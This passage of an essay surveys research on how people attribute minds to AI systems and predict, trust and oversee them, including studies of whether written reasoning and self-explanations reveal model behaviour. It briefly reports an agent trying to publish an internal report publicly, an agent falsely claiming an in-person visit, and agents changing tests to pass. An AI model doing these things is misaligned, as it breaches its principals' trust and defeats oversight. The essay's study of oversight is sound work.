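|---|---|---|
| Physical | The numbers in the network and the user's words fix the odds of each next word | The exact odds, but only by running the model |
| Design | Training has made the model write text that resembles real text and that people like | Something that looks like a reference, whether or not the paper exists |
| Intentional | A knowledgeable assistant wants to be helpful and honest | A real paper, or an admission that it knows of none |

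Early versions of ChatGPT often invented references, as one would expect from the design stance. On familiar subjects, the design stance and the intentional stance usually lead to the same predictions, so a user can rely on the intentional stance for months without noticing where it fails.

### When people see a mind

People see minds in only some of the things they use. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) presents a theory of anthropomorphism, the habit of giving nonhuman things human characteristics. According to the theory, people are more likely to do this when knowledge about people comes readily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand and predict the thing, and when they want company.

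A chatbot that writes "I" in fluent sentences easily meets the first condition. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) argues that public belief in AI minds owes much to developers' deliberate design choices as well as to better technology. The wish for company probably matters more to users of companion apps than to programmers reviewing code.

People's wish to understand and predict a machine grows when it behaves oddly, which makes this wish important for oversight. Harris (2020), reviewing this research, notes that people are more likely to anthropomorphise a thing that doesn't work as intended, because attributing the fault to a mind gives them back some sense of control. An overseer may therefore be most inclined to explain an agent by its motives just after it has done something strange, when a guess based on human motives may be least reliable.

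People also distinguish kinds of mind. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys. Each respondent compared 13 characters, such as a baby, God and a sociable robot, two at a time on one of 18 mental capacities. The answers fell along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience includes hunger, fear, pain and joy, while agency includes self-control, memory, planning and thought. Respondents rated the baby high in experience and low in agency, and God the reverse. They rated the robot as having some agency and almost no experience.

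### What people attribute to language models

People attribute a similar profile to language models. In July 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 US adults about ChatGPT. According to the University of Waterloo, about two thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to it, and people who used it more attributed more consciousness to it. But the two thirds included everyone who answered above the lowest point on a 100-point scale, and the average answer was only 26.

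For their next study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto and Fleming worked with the philosopher Jonathan Birch and asked 410 US adults the same question in the summer of 2024. This time 57% gave an answer above the minimum, and the median answer was 6. The researchers suspect that the results differed from the earlier ones because the samples differed, and doubt that opinion had shifted. On average, people rated ChatGPT at 59 for capacities related to intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, and at 12 for those related to experience, such as fear and happiness. Unlike in the earlier study, people who used chatbots more did not attribute more consciousness to ChatGPT, though people who used companion apps more did.

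Shevlin reports a Global Dialogues survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. Respondents said they were persuaded mostly by behaviour that seemed to adapt to them, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question, and less by expressions of sympathy. Some may no longer believe it, so the figure doesn't show that a third of users currently hold this view.

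*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites evidence that people see more consciousness in a model that speaks emotionally, refers to its past or writes "I might be wrong". A developer who adds such hedges to make a model more candid may also make it seem more like a person.

### Does seeing a mind make people follow advice?

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming tested whether people who see a mind in a machine trust it too much. Their 410 participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the people receiving it. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed.

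People who thought ChatGPT more conscious were, if anything, slightly less likely to switch. The correlation was −0.10, and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one. Intelligence and experience had opposite relations to advice-taking:

- A rating of intelligence 10 points higher went with about 3 percentage points more switching.
- A rating of experience 10 points higher went with about 10 percentage points less switching, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 20.

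The second figure, 10 points, seems to describe people who saw almost no intelligence in ChatGPT, because the statistical model let the effect of each rating depend on the other. For someone who gave it an average intelligence rating, the drop was probably nearer 4 or 5 points. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts. The pattern might be different for advice about a marriage.

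In one study, people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't follow it more often. The study measured which mental qualities people attributed to ChatGPT but didn't manipulate those attributions, so it can't show that seeing intelligence in a model causes people to follow its advice.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change which mental capacities people attribute to language models. They made three videos, each under five minutes and based on one of Dennett's stances, that presented language models as machines, as tools for certain tasks, or as companions. In November 2024, 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI watched a randomly chosen video or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how far language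 models had each of 40 mental capacities.

| Average rating | Companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two ratings by about half a point each, and the machine and tool videos didn't lower them. But the companion video didn't make people more trusting. Viewers of the tool video trusted the models' output most, at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for companion video viewers.

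A second experiment, with 604 people in August 2025, tested whether the videos changed behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One answer said that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving there is banned. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but it had no measurable effect on how much participants relied on Theta.

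The machine video did make people less likely to agree with Theta when it contradicted itself. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of its consistent answers and 62% of its inconsistent ones. Those who had watched the machine video agreed with 87% and 57%. This suggests that a mechanical description makes people a little more alert to visible faults. That alertness couldn't help them much in this study, because Chen and colleagues made the inconsistent answers right half the time. In real use, a contradiction is probably a better sign of error.

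People can also feel threatened by an AI that seems to have a mind. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read descriptions of an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Sentience did more than autonomy to make people see a mind in the AI and care about how others treat AI, but autonomy did more to make them feel threatened. People also more readily assumed that a sentient AI was autonomous than that an autonomous AI was sentient.

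That last result suggests that overseers may credit an emotional chatbot with more independence than it has, and see little mind in an agent that writes in a flat, technical style while it changes files and runs commands. How much harm an agent can do depends on its permissions and abilities, which overseers can't judge from its tone. But the participants were reading about imaginary systems, and people who work with a real one may react differently.

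### Where the human analogy misleads

Treating an agent as though it has a goal often gives useful predictions. An overseer who assumes that an agent wants to finish its task will expect it to try another route when the first is blocked, and agents often do. But people also attribute other beliefs and desires to the agent without noticing, which can lead to wrong predictions. After an upload failed, Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site. This behaviour fitted a simple desire to deliver the report, and would surprise only someone who assumed that Claude also had an employee's concern for keeping company documents private. We can safely attribute Dennett's list of basic desires to humans because they share a biology and grow up among other people, but an overseer has to find out which desires, if any, a model's training has given it.

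Folk psychology also encourages people to accept a stated reason as the real one. If a friend says they are tired, we normally believe them. Shevlin argues that a model's statements about its inner states deserve less weight, because a system trained on human writing would produce them whether or not they were true. In an experiment at Anthropic, a copy of Claude running a vending machine business wrote that it had visited an address in person and that it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Claude had made no such visit and could not wear clothes. The same doubt applies when an agent explains why it deleted a file. Researchers have tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer.

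An explanation is evidence only to the extent that a false one would have looked different. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI agent took an improper shortcut, and that an agent that worked properly always gives a plausible account. If an agent that cheated would give an equally plausible account 90% of the time, hearing one lowers the chance of a shortcut only to 9%. If a human colleague who cheated would give a plausible account only half the time, hearing the same account from them would lower the chance from 10% to 5%. These invented numbers illustrate why fluency makes explanations less informative.

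People who see an AI system as a mind may also infer that its character is stable. A colleague who has been careful for a month will probably be careful tomorrow, although psychologists have found that people's conduct also varies considerably with the situation. A small change in wording can change a model's behaviour. An agent that edits twenty test files carefully may be less careful with the scripts that deploy software, where its instructions and surroundings are different. A model is steadier than a person in that it doesn't have bad days, and an evaluator can give it the same task a hundred times. Its good record is strong evidence of how it will handle similar tasks, but much weaker evidence for new kinds of task.

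People also take confidence as a sign of knowledge. This is reasonable with a colleague, whose reputation would suffer if they were often confidently wrong, but a model can sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong. Dennett's rule for beliefs can also mislead. We assume that a person who was present when somebody loaded a gun knows that it is loaded. An overseer who has watched an agent open a settings file may likewise assume that it knows the settings, but agents sometimes contradict what they read or decided hours earlier.

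### The case that models have beliefs and desires

None of these errors shows that folk psychology is the wrong theory for language models. People also misread one another, and that doesn't show that humans have no beliefs. *AI and World Models* (2026) flatly denies that a language model contains beliefs, feelings, consciousness or intelligence, and it treats a model's denial of being conscious as accurate. But if training explains why models produce claims to have feelings, it can also explain the denials, so neither is much use as evidence.

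A more common argument is that a language model only predicts the next word. Shevlin replies that one can describe almost any intelligent system at several levels. A full account of a network's arithmetic doesn't by itself rule out beliefs, just as a full account of the nerve cells that respond to heat wouldn't show that nobody feels warm. But Shevlin thinks the mechanism matters for some mental states. Nausea and pain seem tied to particular bodily processes, while belief and desire depend more on what a state does, so a machine could more easily have them.

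Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make the fuller case in two steps. They first ask whether models represent the world, which means having internal states that can be true or false of it. One of their main examples is a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model never saw a board or the rules. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to identify from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and it was wrong 1.7% of the time. When they left every game with one of the four possible opening moves out of the model's training, it still played well after that opening. Memorised sequences can't easily explain this. Representing the board seems to have helped the model predict the next move, and representing the world may likewise help a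 larger model predict the next word.

To count as beliefs and desires, representations also have to guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents, which break a goal into parts, write a plan, run tests and change the plan when it fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes certain things about the code, wants to satisfy the user and intends to carry out its plan. On Dennett's view, that would be enough, because a system really does have beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) likewise concludes that many philosophical theories allow such systems to have beliefs and desires.

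Goldstein and Levinstein conclude more cautiously that models do represent the world but that it remains an open question whether they have beliefs and desires. Two objections to attributing desires to an agent are that its goals come from the user's instructions and that many agents keep no memory between sessions. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious objection is that small changes in a prompt can change behaviour so much that no single set of goals explains it. They reply that each session might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem, or that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the behaviour.

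The two replies would lead an overseer to expect different behavior. If each session is a separate agent, good conduct in one is weak evidence of good conduct on another kind of task. If every session serves the goal of pleasing the user, the overseer should expect all of them to produce work that looks better than it is.

A middle position treats the chatbot as playing a character. Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend this as a way to use folk psychology without taking it literally, much as a theatre audience predicts what Hamlet will do. Shevlin finds this position hard to sustain, partly because companion apps are designed to make users forget that they are watching a performance. Another difficulty is that a human actor's own intentions explain why the character behaves consistently, so anyone who denies that the model has intentions needs another explanation for why the predictions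 work.

### Having a mind and being predictable as one

Most philosophers separate the question of whether a model has a mind from the question of whether treating it as one predicts its behaviour, though Dennett ties belief closely to predictive success. Theriault and Young (2014) observe that a driver can say a car has a mind of its own without believing it. A being could also have a rich inner life and still be hard for people to predict. Consciousness is a further question, because a system that truly had beliefs might still feel nothing.

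Overseers can test predictions based on an AI system's apparent beliefs and desires without settling whether it really has them. Someone who refuses to talk about an agent's goals because "it's only a program" may fail to foresee that it will look for a way around a restriction, while someone who talks this way too freely may also expect loyalty or embarrassment. Treating the system as if it had beliefs and desires is often the best method available to a person with a few seconds to judge a command, because nobody can work through billions of numbers in their head. They will predict better if they treat each belief and desire as a guess to be checked.

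Suppose an agent has to make a program pass its tests, and one of the tests is wrong. An overseer who thinks the agent wants the program to work will expect it to report the faulty test, while one who thinks it wants the tests to pass will expect it to change the program until the faulty test passes. Giving the agent twenty tasks of this kind would show which description predicts its behavior better, even if philosophers still disagreed about whether the agent wants anything.

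## Predicting what an AI system will do

Few overseers have time to give an agent twenty test tasks. They usually see it succeed or fail at one or two things and guess what else it can do. Such guesses work fairly well with people, since someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add fractions. An AI system's abilities may not be correlated in the same way. The intentional stance doesn't solve this problem, because knowing what an agent is trying to do doesn't reveal whether it can succeed.

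### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this kind of guess the human generalization function in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), the probability a person gives to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to another question, *x′*. The difference between this and the person's earlier estimate, *b*(*x* | *f*), measures how much the answer to *x′* changed their mind.

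The researchers collected 18,972 examples through an online survey. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 sets that developers use to test models, on subjects from law to moral philosophy. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds and used more of those.

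People generalised in predictable ways. Given one case where people had changed their minds and one where they hadn't, the small model identified which was which about 81% of the time. It predicted that a wrong answer would change minds in 46% of random pairs, compared with 32% for a right answer. For instance, when an AI system failed a basic question about colour, people became less confident that it could answer a hard chemistry question, but a correct answer to the colour question raised their confidence little.

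When a person solves one problem, we expect them to solve similar ones, but this inference can fail with a language model. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which football players had swapped positions in one puzzle but failed on another with nearly the same wording. People who saw its first answer became more confident that it would solve the second.

Vafa and colleagues use an example to show how a better model can produce worse results. Suppose a user has 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only the arithmetic. Model B can do the arithmetic and the multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus. The user tries A on some calculus, sees it fail, and gives it only the arithmetic. After seeing B solve a multivariable problem, the user concludes that it can do any mathematics and gives it all 300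 questions, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user hands over | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Net value if a mistake cancels half a right answer | 100 | 150 |
| Net value if a mistake cancels five right answers | 100 | −300 |

B is at least as good as A on every question, and it is the better choice when mistakes do little harm. When mistakes do serious harm, the user would do better with A, because its limits are easy to guess.

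To see whether real models showed this pattern, the researchers scored eight of them. A model scored well if people expected it to succeed on the questions it got right and fail on those it got wrong. The researchers then gave wrong answers more weight, to represent users who would rely on a model only if they were 90%, 95% or 99% sure it would be right.

| Score by how sure the user has to be | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
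|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when mistakes and successes counted equally and worst when mistakes counted most heavily. One likely reason is that a better model gets more of the first questions right, which raises people's expectations for the remaining questions, including those it can't answer.

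The reversal is very small, though. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on the chance of success people gave a model on the questions it got wrong. The figures imply that this was about 62 or 63% for GPT-4 and about 61% for Alpaca, a much weaker model. The researchers estimated these expectations with their small model on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a gap of one or two points may be chance. The score also averages expectations instead of counting the questions people would hand over, and someone who insists on 99% certainty would hand over few questions if their expectations were around 62%. The worked example shows that a more capable model can do worse when people choose which questions to give it, but the data are only weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

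### Do people expect AI to find the same things hard?

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), a later experimental study, proposes that people expect an AI model to struggle with the tasks that people find hard. They would therefore treat a failure on an easy task or a success on a hard one as especially revealing about the model's ability.

One study used 414 school mathematics problems to test how people predict ChatGPT's performance. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%, but how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the harder problems, though this effect was only half as strong as when they predicted a person's performance. They also lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

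This habit can lead people to use AI for everything or for nothing. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems. People solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants ended with this policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% ended with the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything. The groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

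On ten easy and ten hard problems, the best policy would give 14.4 right answers on average, the AI alone 13.2 and people alone 10.1. Compared with the best policy, using the AI for everything would lose only 1.2 right answers, while rejecting it because it had failed something easy would lose 4.3.

Dreyfuss and Raux also found signs of such rejection among parents looking at a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the parents saw useless answers from real conversations. One group saw answers that a person might have given after misunderstanding the question, and the other saw stranger ones. For example, if a parent asked which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it would be the first kind of answer, and a comparison of baby foods would be the second. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of the second. The chatbot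 was usually right, so a strange mistake may have put people off a useful tool.

A more recent experiment did not find the expected larger drop in reliance after mistakes on easy tasks than after mistakes on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen it fail on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

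The experiment could have missed an effect of a cent or two, and a survey question about how well people expected AI to perform did show a small effect in the predicted direction. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of errors if they can recognize it. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to spot. A pattern is much harder to spot when an overseer sees an agent's failures weeks apart, in unrelated tasks.

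Participants who saw more errors bid only slightly less to use the tool. If participants expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, using it was worth 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. They bid 27 cents and 21 cents, so their bids fell by about 6 cents when the value fell by 20. Those who had seen a good record undervalued the tool most. Some of them may have doubted themselves more than the tool, because they had to write their own instructions for it.

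Tasks that people find difficult are sometimes difficult for AI systems too. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments and asked human experts how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. The models were more accurate on the predictions that experts considered easier. In other kinds of work, human difficulty is useless as a guide to AI performance, so an overseer has to find out whether it is useful for the work they are overseeing.

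Correcting people's expectations of an AI may take more than a few examples. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together even after seeing evidence that they didn't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that participants projected their own preferences onto an AI when predicting its choices.

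### Can readers follow a model's reasoning?

An overseer could instead ask the system what it can do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chance of success on 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Such estimates could help an overseer decide what to check first, but not how much to trust the work. In *SciPredict*, the models' own ratings were a worse guide to their accuracy than the experts' ratings.

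Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to show directly how they reached a conclusion. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which reasoning steps affected later ones.

The researchers had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve the same 15 simple arithmetic problems, then split the written reasoning into sentences. To find out whether an earlier sentence had influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, left everything else in place, and had the model write the later sentence again. They removed all randomness from the models' writing, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another AI model compared the old and new sentences, and the researchers used only the cases where the meaning had plainly changed or plainly stayed the same.

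They used these results to make 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, readers saw the reasoning up to a certain sentence and had to pick which one of four marked earlier sentences changed that sentence when deleted. As a hint, they also saw how the changed sentence began. The 80 readers all had university degrees and could earn a bonus for doing well. They got 29% right on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The best reader got 48%.

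One of the problems shows why they found this so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the total distance. At one point it writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The reader has to choose between these earlier sentences:

| Earlier sentence | Does deleting it change the later one? |
|---|---|
| A remark that James is doing sprints | No |
| A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres | No |
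| "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | Yes |
| A remark that it should first understand the components | No |

Deleting the remark about going step by step, which seems empty, makes the model start planning what to find first instead of listing the facts. The restatement looks like the obvious answer because it contains the number, but when it is deleted, the model can still find the number in the original problem.

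Readers were looking for the sentence that logically supported the later one, while the test measured which sentence affected what the model wrote next. These differ even in human writing. If a fact appears twice, deleting one copy changes nothing, although the writer did rely on the fact. Part of the low score therefore comes from how Levy and colleagues define influence. The score does show that readers can't tell by reading which sentences affected what the model wrote next, even on problems they could easily solve themselves, but it doesn't show that they misunderstood the arithmetic.

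Readers who took longer did no better, and neither did those with a scientific education or experience with AI. On half of the questions, at least 50% of readers chose the same answer, and that answer was right only about 40% of the time. Readers scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% on Qwen3's. The second score is worse than guessing, which suggests that readers shared a consistent idea of how reasoning works that led them away from the right sentence. There were few questions for each model, so the difference between the two scores may depend partly on which questions the researchers chose.

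*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why written reasoning can help a model without explaining what the model does. It compares the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard but loses their memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board, think, and add one word. They would write down whatever they needed to continue, perhaps in abbreviations only they understood, and much of their thinking would never reach the board. Similarly, a model produces its text one small piece at a time, and only the text carries over from one piece to the next.

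The same paper gives the example of the series 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the earlier ones, but the list doesn't show the formula. The program could even add ten to every number it wrote and subtract ten whenever it read one, and still get the right result. Notes that are useful to a program can therefore mislead an outsider, though the example doesn't establish how often a model's notes do. Models learn to write from human text, so their words probably carry their ordinary meaning most of the time.

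An agent's written reasoning can still help an overseer find misconduct. If the agent writes that it will change a test to make it pass, the overseer has good reason to look at the test. The absence of such a statement is weaker evidence that the agent did nothing wrong, because a model can leave out what influenced it, and training can make it do so more often.

### Do explanations help people predict answers?

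Researchers can test an explanation without knowing what happened inside the model. They show people a question and the model's answer, with or without the explanation, then change the question and ask them to predict the new answer. If people predict better with the explanation, they have learned something about the model from it. This measure is called counterfactual simulatability. For example, if a model gives low income as its reason for rejecting a loan, a reader should expect it to approve the same application with a higher income. If the model still rejects it, the explanation was misleading, even if it sounded sensible.

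In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether GPT-4's explanations helped 28 volunteers predict its answers. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, then predicted its answers to altered versions of those questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

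A gain of two percentage points in so small a study could easily be chance. It might also come from seeing the same question a second time, which could have raised confidence too. Still, such a small gain alongside higher confidence should worry anyone who relies on explanations. If larger studies find the same pattern, explanations do far more to make people feel they understand a model than to improve their predictions of what it will do.

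The results depended on how the researchers changed the question. When they added relevant facts, people's accuracy rose from 76% without the explanation to 82% with it. When they reversed one of the question's assumptions, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

The volunteers' notes give some idea of why. Explanations helped when they included a rule that also applied to the new question. For example, one volunteer read that certain programmes provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict how GPT-4 would answer a question about "few" students. Explanations didn't help when the new question changed a condition they hadn't covered. Sometimes they did harm by including a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new answer, which could lead people to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer read a comparison between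 mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth also had AI models make the predictions. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. The models could decline to guess, so these gains aren't directly comparable with the human ones. On the questions that people also answered, a model's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so the models are poor substitutes for human participants.

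In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tried to explain odd model behaviour that nobody had planted. They gave models tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. An AI investigator picked out unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompt in different ways to see what made the behaviour stop. All the predictors in the study were models.

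In one case, Google's Gemma 3 explained a piece of code that picks a random whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2. The result lies between 2 and 11, but in 26 of 30 attempts Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 attempts. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of doing the addition. A human reviewer who saw only the wrong answer might reasonably have concluded that Gemma couldn't do the arithmetic.

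The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. They also gave it three tools that read a model's internal activity and describe it in words or as a list of features. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

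Training worked better. After being trained on the results of such experiments, models became much better at predicting how an edit would change their own behaviour, even in kinds of cases that weren't in the training. But a second model trained on the same facts about the first predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning facts about behaviour that an outside observer could also learn, not from a model's special access to its own workings.

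Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims about what would have changed the behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. Strong predictors could already predict fairly well from the conversation alone, and relying on the explanations made their predictions worse. Human experts might make the same mistake, but the study didn't test any.

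Someone who can rerun the model doesn't have to rely on its explanation. Renaming two inputs and rerunning the code question takes a few minutes, and a full investigation by an AI cost one or two dollars. Rerunning is harder when an agent has spent six hours on a task or has already sent an email. An overseer can still use the explanation then to decide which change to try first on a copy of the task.

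### Expectations that go out of date

Accurate expectations about an AI system hold only until the system changes. New models have arrived every few months, and people tend to underestimate processes that grow by a constant proportion. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) defines this exponential growth bias as a tendency to treat such growth as linear when judging it intuitively.

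In a classic 1975 experiment, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later. The index almost triples each year, so the answer is about 22,000. In experiments of this kind, it was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure.

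A follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes a simple model that fits such answers, in which people multiply by a constant factor that is far too small. In the pollution example, the true factor is *e*, or about 2.7, a year. The model reduces the exponent to a fifth or less, which gives a factor of about *e*^0.2, or 1.2. Starting from 148, five years of growth at that rate gives a guess of only about 400. Showing people more of the series didn't help.

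People judged exponential growth better when the numbers were presented differently. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) found much less bias when people were told how long a quantity took to double than when they were told its growth rate. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people did considerably better with a falling series than a rising one. People might therefore understand an AI system's falling cost per task better than its rising number of tasks per dollar.

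Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low, as growth bias would lead us to expect. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting world events) underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd calculates that a forecaster would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

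Todd had made the same mistake in an article of March 2025, which underestimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. In it, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, by 2030. Many readers accused Todd of repeating company leaders' hype. Todd expected four sources of progress to last through 2028: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that lets them work as agents. All four have lasted so far.

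Growth bias fits the direction of most of these errors, but it may not explain them. Company leaders presumably have much the same intuitions about growth as everyone else, yet they expected slightly too much. Todd based the estimates for 2026 on existing trends continuing, which is the usual remedy for growth bias, and they were still too low.

Some people who expected very fast growth made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems speeding up AI research until they far surpassed humans. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%, a rate at which twelve months of predicted progress would take sixteen months.

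The low forecasts have other plausible causes. Superforecasters rely heavily on past rates of change, which works well in world politics, where most things stay the same from year to year. Members of the public may have been thinking of a chatbot they last tried a year earlier. All the forecasts also covered the same 18 months, so one unusually fast period could have made nearly all of them too low. To find out how much growth bias contributes, researchers could show some forecasters the record of AI progress as growth rates and others the same record as doubling times. If those who saw doubling times expected faster progress, growth bias would be at least part of the cause.

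An overseer who underestimates a new model may waste time checking work that it now does reliably. A more dangerous mistake is to overlook new things the model might do. Someone who remembers that last year's agent gave up when it met a locked folder may not ask what this year's agent would try instead. Running the same few tasks on each new model, including some that the old one failed, would correct both mistakes more reliably than a general impression that AI is improving quickly.

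## Knowing whether one's own checking worked

An overseer has to predict their own performance as well as the AI system's. A developer who has looked over an agent's code for five minutes usually decides whether to keep looking based on how sure they feel. This works only if people feel less sure when they have missed something.

Researchers have two measures of how well people judge their own checking. One is calibration, the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated reviewer is 80% sure about each of a hundred decisions, about 80 of them will be right. People can be fairly well calibrated. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), human participants answered 66% of yes-or-no questions correctly and believed they had answered 70% correctly.

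Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A reviewer who is 80% sure of each of 100 decisions, and right about 80 of them, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which 20 to check again. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes the opposite case, a person who reports 99% confidence in every wrong answer. That person is very overconfident, but if they report 100% confidence in every right answer, anyone who knows this can pick out all their mistakes.

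### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding of things like zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of the mechanism, answered a question that required knowing it, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower.

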